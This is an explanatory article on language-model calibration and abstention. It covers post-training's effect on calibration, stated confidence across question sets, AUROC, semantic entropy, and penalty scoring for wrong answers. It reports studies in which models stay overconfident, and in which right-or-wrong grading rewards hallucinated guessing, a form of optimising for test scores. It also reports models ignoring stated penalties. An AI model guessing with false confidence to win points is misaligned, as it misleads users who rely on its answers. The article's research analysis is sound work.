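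OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and then adjusted it with human feedback. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented that this adjustment made calibration worse. GPT-4 was still clearly better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were correct 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time.

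### Why a base model should be calibrated over meanings

Base models are trained to predict the next token, so it isn't surprising that their token probabilities are calibrated. It is less obvious why the share of sampled answers with a given meaning should also be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. To measure this calibration, the researchers sample many answers to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The largest group's share of the answers is the confidence, and the answer counts as correct if that group matches the answer key.

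Suppose that on a certain set of questions, 70% of a model's probability goes to answers with one meaning, but that meaning is correct for only 60% of the questions. Training minimises the prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. The part of the loss that depends on the 70% is, on average per question,

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

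If the model gave those answers 60% instead, the loss would fall to about 0.673. An overconfident model could therefore have predicted the text better with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have found such adjustments.

Their argument has three steps, which differ in how well they support them:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. | Proved |
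| Training a base model leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related claim |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will divide among meanings. | Proved only that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment if it had these predictions, not that training would find it |

The last step is necessary because a model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, but that token might be "It's", which could also begin an answer that means Rome. The model therefore has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes anything, though it doesn't have to identify the right one.

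Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. There is no reason to expect calibration after post-training with human preferences or automatic rewards, because such training doesn't minimise the prediction loss. Written reasoning should also disrupt calibration, because on a hard maths problem the model can't predict its final answer before working it out.

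They tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers to each question, asking the model for a short answer, a full sentence or written reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and were typically overconfident. Poor calibration can arise when a model is trained on preferences between pairs of replies. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example replies were much better calibrated than a version that was then trained on preferences. Training on example replies still minimises the prediction loss, so this result fits the explanation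 that minimising that loss produces calibration.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning were *underconfident* on maths. Confidence here is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with its most common answer. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was nearly always correct, but confidence was much lower. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is correct.

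The experiments support the explanation as a whole but don't confirm each step. In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, before a model wrote anything, what share of its answers would have each meaning. On school maths problems, the models whose answers were predicted more accurately were also better calibrated.

The theory implies calibration only when the questions and answers are like those in the training text. It therefore does not rule out errors that many people share. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a base model could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without contradicting their theory.

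The one difference from Kadavath and colleagues' results is that calibration over meanings didn't improve with capability in base models that answered directly. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions, where part of the task is handling the lettered format.

### How much post-training changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of post-training on six open models, using the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. The post-trained versions answered in their usual chat format:

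| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 15.8 percentage points on average. The increase was still 13.1 points when the researchers gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, so the chat format accounts for only a small part of it.

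The damage ranges from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Other kinds of fine-tuning may do no harm. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that process both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change in calibration.

### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Most people see only the text a model writes, so the confidence it states there matters more to them than the underlying probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before carrying it out. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were correct 79% of the time.

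This average hides large differences. The table shows two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3:

| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: accuracy | o3: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Life expectancy | 55% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
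| Prewritten answers, about half of them false | 52% | 76% | 52% | 54% |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |

(For the prewritten answers, "accuracy" is the share that were true, and the models only stated how likely each answer was to be correct.)

GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 36% to 97%, while its average confidence stayed between 60% and 93%. It was therefore very overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general tendency toward overconfidence, because confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

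The six sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, the set on life expectancy, to vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, averaged 80% confidence, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

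The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Recall of the life tables may explain part of this advantage, but it can't explain all of it. A model that classified the written reasoning found strong evidence of recall in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040.

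This may be consistent with the finding that written reasoning breaks calibration, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often repeated attempts agreed, while Michael and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning and then give a percentage along with its answer. A model might give different answers on different attempts and still reasonably estimate its chance of being right.

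The models also rounded their percentages, much as people do. On LifeEval, 91% of the percentages from non-reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Rounded percentages can still be calibrated, but they can't distinguish a 96% chance of being right from a 99% chance.

### ConfidenceBench and the limits of its baseline

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including newer ones, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One question in the last category asks for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models chose one of four options and stated the probability that it was correct.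 Each model answered every question three times.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

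ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this baseline as a sign of poor calibration, but it isn't one. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, worse than the random guesser. It does worse because an answer with a 60% chance of being right is harder to predict than one that is probably wrong. Flash-Lite's score does show serious miscalibration, since no perfectly calibrated model could be expected to score above 0.25. For the other four models below the baseline, one would need to know their accuracy and ECE.

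The paper also reports that larger models are better calibrated, and that GPT-5 is better calibrated with its standard reasoning effort (Brier score 0.117) than with low effort (0.141). These comparisons have the same problem, because more accurate answers can also lower the Brier score. The paper contrasts the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6, which it reports as the best calibrated, but their published Brier scores are tied.

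The results conflict with a simple version of the hard-easy effect, because the best models were underconfident rather than overconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

The format probably explains part of the difference. When a model has no relevant knowledge about a question with four options, 25% is an obvious confidence to state. LifeEval has no such default, and a model has to work out that its guess has only about a 10% chance of being right to within one year. The best models on ConfidenceBench are also newer than any in the LifeEval study. Both studies found that some models were overconfident, but neither result supports a general rule that language models are.

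### More confidence in the model's own answers

Post-trained models seem to treat an answer differently when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in a possible answer to a question, placing the same answer in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of the "true" token, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. The researchers therefore suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This needs no further training and reduced the ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on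 the method.

The improvement is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. The answers a model chooses itself are right much more often. Using this method on a model that is already underconfident, as o3 was on the reading questions, could make its calibration worse.

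The same design helps to explain a disagreement about stated percentages. Michael and colleagues found that they were usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ECE of 0.51 for stated percentages and only 0.17 for the probabilities of the option letters. But the percentages covered all four options, while the probabilities seem to cover only the chosen one. (The paper describes them as covering all four, but some of its Brier scores are too high for that.)

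In the study by Michael and colleagues, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Token probabilities then measure how consistent the answer is with the model's own reasoning, which makes them a weaker measure of correctness.

### Correcting confidence afterwards

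A developer who has some graded answers can adjust a model's confidence scores without retraining it. The simplest method is to choose the temperature that makes confidence fit accuracy best. In one comparison in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), this reduced the ECE of post-trained models from 21.8% to 4.1%. The paper's own method needs no graded answers because it adjusts the post-trained model using the better-calibrated base model as a guide.

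Such corrections can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same probability. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A correction based on this probability alone has to give all of a model's 1.0 answers the same new confidence, even though some are wrong. The paper's correction still brought the average ECE below 5% on most tests, but it was still 7.4% on a set of medical exam questions.

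A correction may also fail on a different kind of question. Spiess and colleagues fitted one on single lines of code and found that it failed on whole functions.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

If a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, the model earns no extra reward for stating its confidence accurately. Rewards based on human preferences can encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the models used to score replies during this training tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not those replies are correct.

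The Brier score offers a way to reward accurate confidence, but it can't be the whole reward. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0%. Subtracting the squared error from a reward for correctness removes this loophole. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

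$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y - (p-y)^2\bigr] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the model's average score is highest when its stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. The model also scores best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence scores 0.64 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.60. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

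This calculation shows what the reward encourages, not how well a trained model will generalise. An earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues gives some evidence about generalisation, although it used supervised training rather than rewards. They trained an additional output of the model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, its predictions were good for other trivia questions. They also helped to identify which maths, code and story-completion tasks the model could do, but the predicted probabilities for those tasks were poorly calibrated.

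Some of what the model learned was about its own abilities, not just the difficulty of the questions. When two similarly capable models with different training texts were compared, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The predicted chance of success also rose, as it should, when a document containing the answer was added. Training can therefore produce useful estimates, but a developer would still have to check their calibration on each new kind of task.

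### What developers report

Few readers can check the calibration of a commercial model, so most depend on developers to publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All of the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The reviewers describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey and say they may have missed isolated cases.

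They consulted the report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, and their review doesn't include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The complaint is therefore established only for the nine reports. Some developers publish related figures. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic counted "unsure" answers separately from wrong ones. But calibration can't be calculated from that count, because it requires a confidence for each answer.

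Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. This would be easy for multiple-choice questions, short answers, maths and code, because each answer is already graded and the developer would only have to record the model's confidence. The developer should also state how it obtained the confidence and publish the Brier score alongside the ECE, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence could have an ECE near zero.

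## Telling right answers from wrong ones, and declining to answer

A model that gives every answer 65% confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For that, right answers need higher confidence than wrong ones. If they have it, a user can check the doubtful answers first, or the model can reply "I don't know" instead of giving them.

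### What AUROC measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means ranking answers by confidence separates correct from wrong no better than chance.

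The earlier example of 200 answers had 70 right and 30 wrong answers at 90% confidence, and 60 right and 40 wrong ones at 60%. This gives 130 × 70 = 9,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one:

| Right answer's confidence | Wrong answer's confidence | Pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 70 × 40 = 2,800 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | ½ |
| 60% | 60% | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | ½ |
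| 60% | 90% | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 0 |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2{,}800 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2{,}100 + 2{,}400)}{9{,}100} \approx 0.555$$

The confidence in this example therefore ranks answers only slightly better than a constant guess, which ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5.

If we lower every confidence by 30 percentage points, to 60% and 30%, the expected calibration error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. The model is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1.

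Post-training can also damage calibration without changing the ranking much. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four families of small open models through their training stages. Training on preferences between pairs of replies raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average. After a temperature adjustment for each stage, the AUROC differed by no more than 0.016.

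AUROC also depends on the questions. If half of a test asks for capital cities and the other half for strangers' birthdays, a signal that only reflects the type of question will separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. AUROCs from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

### The probability of the chosen option

In a multiple-choice test, the simplest signal is the probability of the letter that the model outputs. Plaut and colleagues measured it for 14 chat models on five sets of questions, with two wordings of the instructions and almost 600,000 prompts in total. These are some of their results:

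| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate models generally ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy had no clear relationship with calibration error (a correlation of −0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that, with the post-training methods of the time, improved models would rank answers better but would not be better calibrated. However, fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and calibration. Equally accurate models can also differ a lot in AUROC, as SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

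AUROC also varied with the type of question. On WinoGrande, where a model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to, the average was only 0.579, although the models answered these questions about as accurately as most of the others. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and they answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

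### Agreement between repeated answers

An open answer has no single letter whose probability a tester could read off. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the spread of meanings over repeated answers instead. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

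where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0, even if they word it in three different ways. If the ten answers give ten different birthdays, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. The lower the entropy, the more likely the answer should be right.

Entropy uses more information than the share of the most common answer. If five of ten answers agree and the other five also agree with one another, the entropy is 0.69. If the other five are all different, it is 1.50. The most common answer has a share of 50% in both cases.

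A much simpler check of this kind has results for recent models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their 2025 paper, had four models answer each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The shares below follow from the published scores, so rounding can shift them by a percentage point or so:

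| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. It helped less with Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions. The wrong answers that model still gave may have been ones it would give consistently.

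No check of this kind can detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it in all ten samples, which makes the semantic entropy 0.

### Classifiers trained on internal activity

In a third approach, researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activity in one of its layers, and train a small classifier to predict from that activity whether each statement is true. In an early test, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Accuracy here is the share of statements classified correctly, so these figures aren't comparable with the AUROCs above.

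Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object that such a classifier may detect something other than truth. If the true statements in its training set are also the ones that people write most often, a classifier that recognises familiar statements would do just as well as one that recognises true ones. One way to tell them apart is to negate the statements, since "Paris is not the capital of France" is false but uses a very familiar combination of words. Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones.

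The activity may still contain information about truth despite this objection. Moon cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues as evidence that models' activity holds information about errors beyond what appears in their answers. But a classifier that relies on familiarity would fail on popular misconceptions, where a warning would be most useful.

A classifier that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may similarly learn only which questions are hard. Moon tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to decide when to answer. It chose no better than a copy trained on another model's right and wrong answers. It had apparently learned which questions language models tend to get wrong, not which ones it could answer itself. A smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B found a slight advantage to training on the model's own answers, as Kadavath and colleagues had found for their models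 in 2022.

Knowing which questions are hard still helps rank answers, but it is misleading when a model is unusually accurate on an obscure subject or does poorly on one that most models handle well.

### Answering only some of the questions

Any of these signals can drive selective answering, in which a system answers if the confidence is above a threshold and declines otherwise. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, and we sort the answers by confidence into five groups of 20. From the most to the least confident group, 19, 17, 14, 10 and 5 answers are correct. Raising the threshold removes the groups one by one, starting with the least confident:

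| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered shows how many questions the model must decline to reach a given error rate. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the curve would be flat at about 35%.

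*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises such a curve by its average accuracy over all thresholds. This average depends both on how often the model is right and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with useless confidence would still score its overall accuracy, so the average can't replace AUROC for comparing how well two models rank their answers.

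Moon asked 12 versions of small open models whether their own answers were correct, then used graded answers to adjust the resulting probabilities. When the models had to answer every question, they got about 47% right. When they answered only if the adjusted probability met a threshold of 50%, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At a threshold of 75%, they answered 17% of the questions and got 82% of those right. At 90%, they answered 4% and got 89% of those right.

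### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give a model no credit for declining to answer. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, answering earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

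Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored makes hallucinations persist after post-training. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores. A model that learns to decline when it is unsure loses the points that lucky guesses would have earned, so it scores lower than a model that guesses.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When Kalai and colleagues told both models how they would be graded, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy.

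In their view, adding a few special tests for hallucination wouldn't change much while the best-known tests still reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, since guessing still has a better expected score than declining to answer when the search finds nothing.

The mathematics shows which policy earns the best score, but not how strongly test scores shape any particular model. Developers can reward caution for other reasons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, gave wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a rate it could not have reached by guessing whenever it was unsure.

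### How large the penalty has to be

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, we set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

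The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Awarding 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

In the example of 100 questions, the best policy changes with the penalty:

| Questions answered | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
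|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 16 |

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only the 40 questions in the two most confident groups, because the next group's accuracy is 70%, below the 75% threshold. With a penalty of 1, answering the questions in the group with 50% accuracy makes no difference to the score.

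Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the tests that developers already use. A model could then guess when the rule favours guessing and decline to answer when it doesn't.

### Objections to penalty scoring

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If a test states its penalty, it can use several values, and nobody has to agree on one. But real users hardly ever say how confident a model should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Such tests can also show whether a model recognises without being told that a mistake would be serious.

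Sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined also leaves out many of the ways people express doubt. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and someone who says "I would guess" can express doubt while still giving an answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their proposal.

When wrong answers carry a high penalty, a model that declines every question scores higher than one whose answers are right less often than the threshold requires. A tester should therefore report the share of questions answered along with the score.

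### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested the four models in the table above with the scoring rules stated. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also responded to a rule of always guessing, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each still scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

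Wang and colleagues found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

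The researchers then applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, scaled to the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. This explains only part of the low scores, because all ten models still scored below zero after the correction. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on these questions, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points, so it would have answered too often even if it had used its stated confidence perfectly.

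Moon found that small models responded to the wording of the instructions much more than to the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, his 12 models declined 20% of the questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, though it should have raised the share or left it unchanged.

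The models declined over 90% of the questions even at the 50% threshold, although about 47% of their answers would have been right. A tester who saw only the rise from 20% to 91% might miss this and conclude that the models had become careful.

Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. He measured how much their decisions changed with the threshold, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its decisions about its own answers still barely changed with the threshold. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't be the only reason these models fail to follow the rule.

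Models can be more likely to decline questions they would get wrong, even if they decline too many or too few overall. In 1,000 trials reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its calibrated token probability was low. Token probability had about ten times the effect of other predictors, such as question difficulty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared reasoning models' answers with their later decisions to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly.

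The studies differ in their models, questions and instructions, so it isn't clear why the four models Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted to the stakes more than the others. None of the models discussed here reliably put the threshold where the stated rule required.

### Training the decision, or making it outside the model

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule by training it on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at 50%, but only 17% at the easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%.

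Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But at 75% it still did no better than a model that always declines, and it again answered nearly everything when told to be brief.

These results come from one training method and mostly from one small model. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same method scored better than always declining at the unseen 75% threshold. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside. Teaching a model one level of caution may be easier than teaching it to adjust its caution on request.

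If separate software applies the threshold, the model doesn't have to follow the rule itself. The software gets an answer from the model, estimates the chance that it is right, and shows it only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Plaut and colleagues chose their thresholds using just 20 graded questions per model. When each wrong answer lost 2 points, this method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. GPT-4 Turbo gained less because it had fewer wrong answers to withhold.

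Such software never answers more questions when the threshold rises, but its estimates can be wrong for a new kind of question. Moon adjusted the estimates using TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. When the estimates were adjusted using PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious.

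## Comparing results across tasks when answer keys are imperfect

A confidence threshold that works for one set of trivia questions can fail on another, and accuracy is just as hard to compare across tasks. Whether 90% is a good score depends on how the testers chose the questions, what they counted as one answer, and how many of their reference answers are correct.

### What a score of 90% is worth

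The baseline is the score that a program could get without knowing anything about the individual questions. With four options, random guessing gets 25%. Model A, which accepted all 1,000 statements in the earlier example, got 90% only because 90% of them were true. To allow for this, we can calculate how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score the model has covered:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

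| Task | Baseline | Adjusted score of a model that gets 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, 90% of the statements true | 90% | 0% |
| True or false, half the statements true | 50% | 80% |
| Four options | 25% | 87% |
| Naming a birthday | 0.3% | 90% |

This adjustment doesn't account for difficulty. Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as a set of 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs get 65% and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. A score of 90% would be impressive on that test but ordinary on a quiz about capital cities, even if both had four options per question.

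The way testers select questions can distort a score even more. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the organisers tested every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

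This selection can push scores below chance. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 35 yes-or-no questions from the exam. Random guessing would get about half right, but the models got only 10% to 28%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues see this as a systematic attraction to wrong answers. The selection probably explains much of it, because a yes-or-no question survived only if leading models answered it wrong, and similar models will often make the same mistake.

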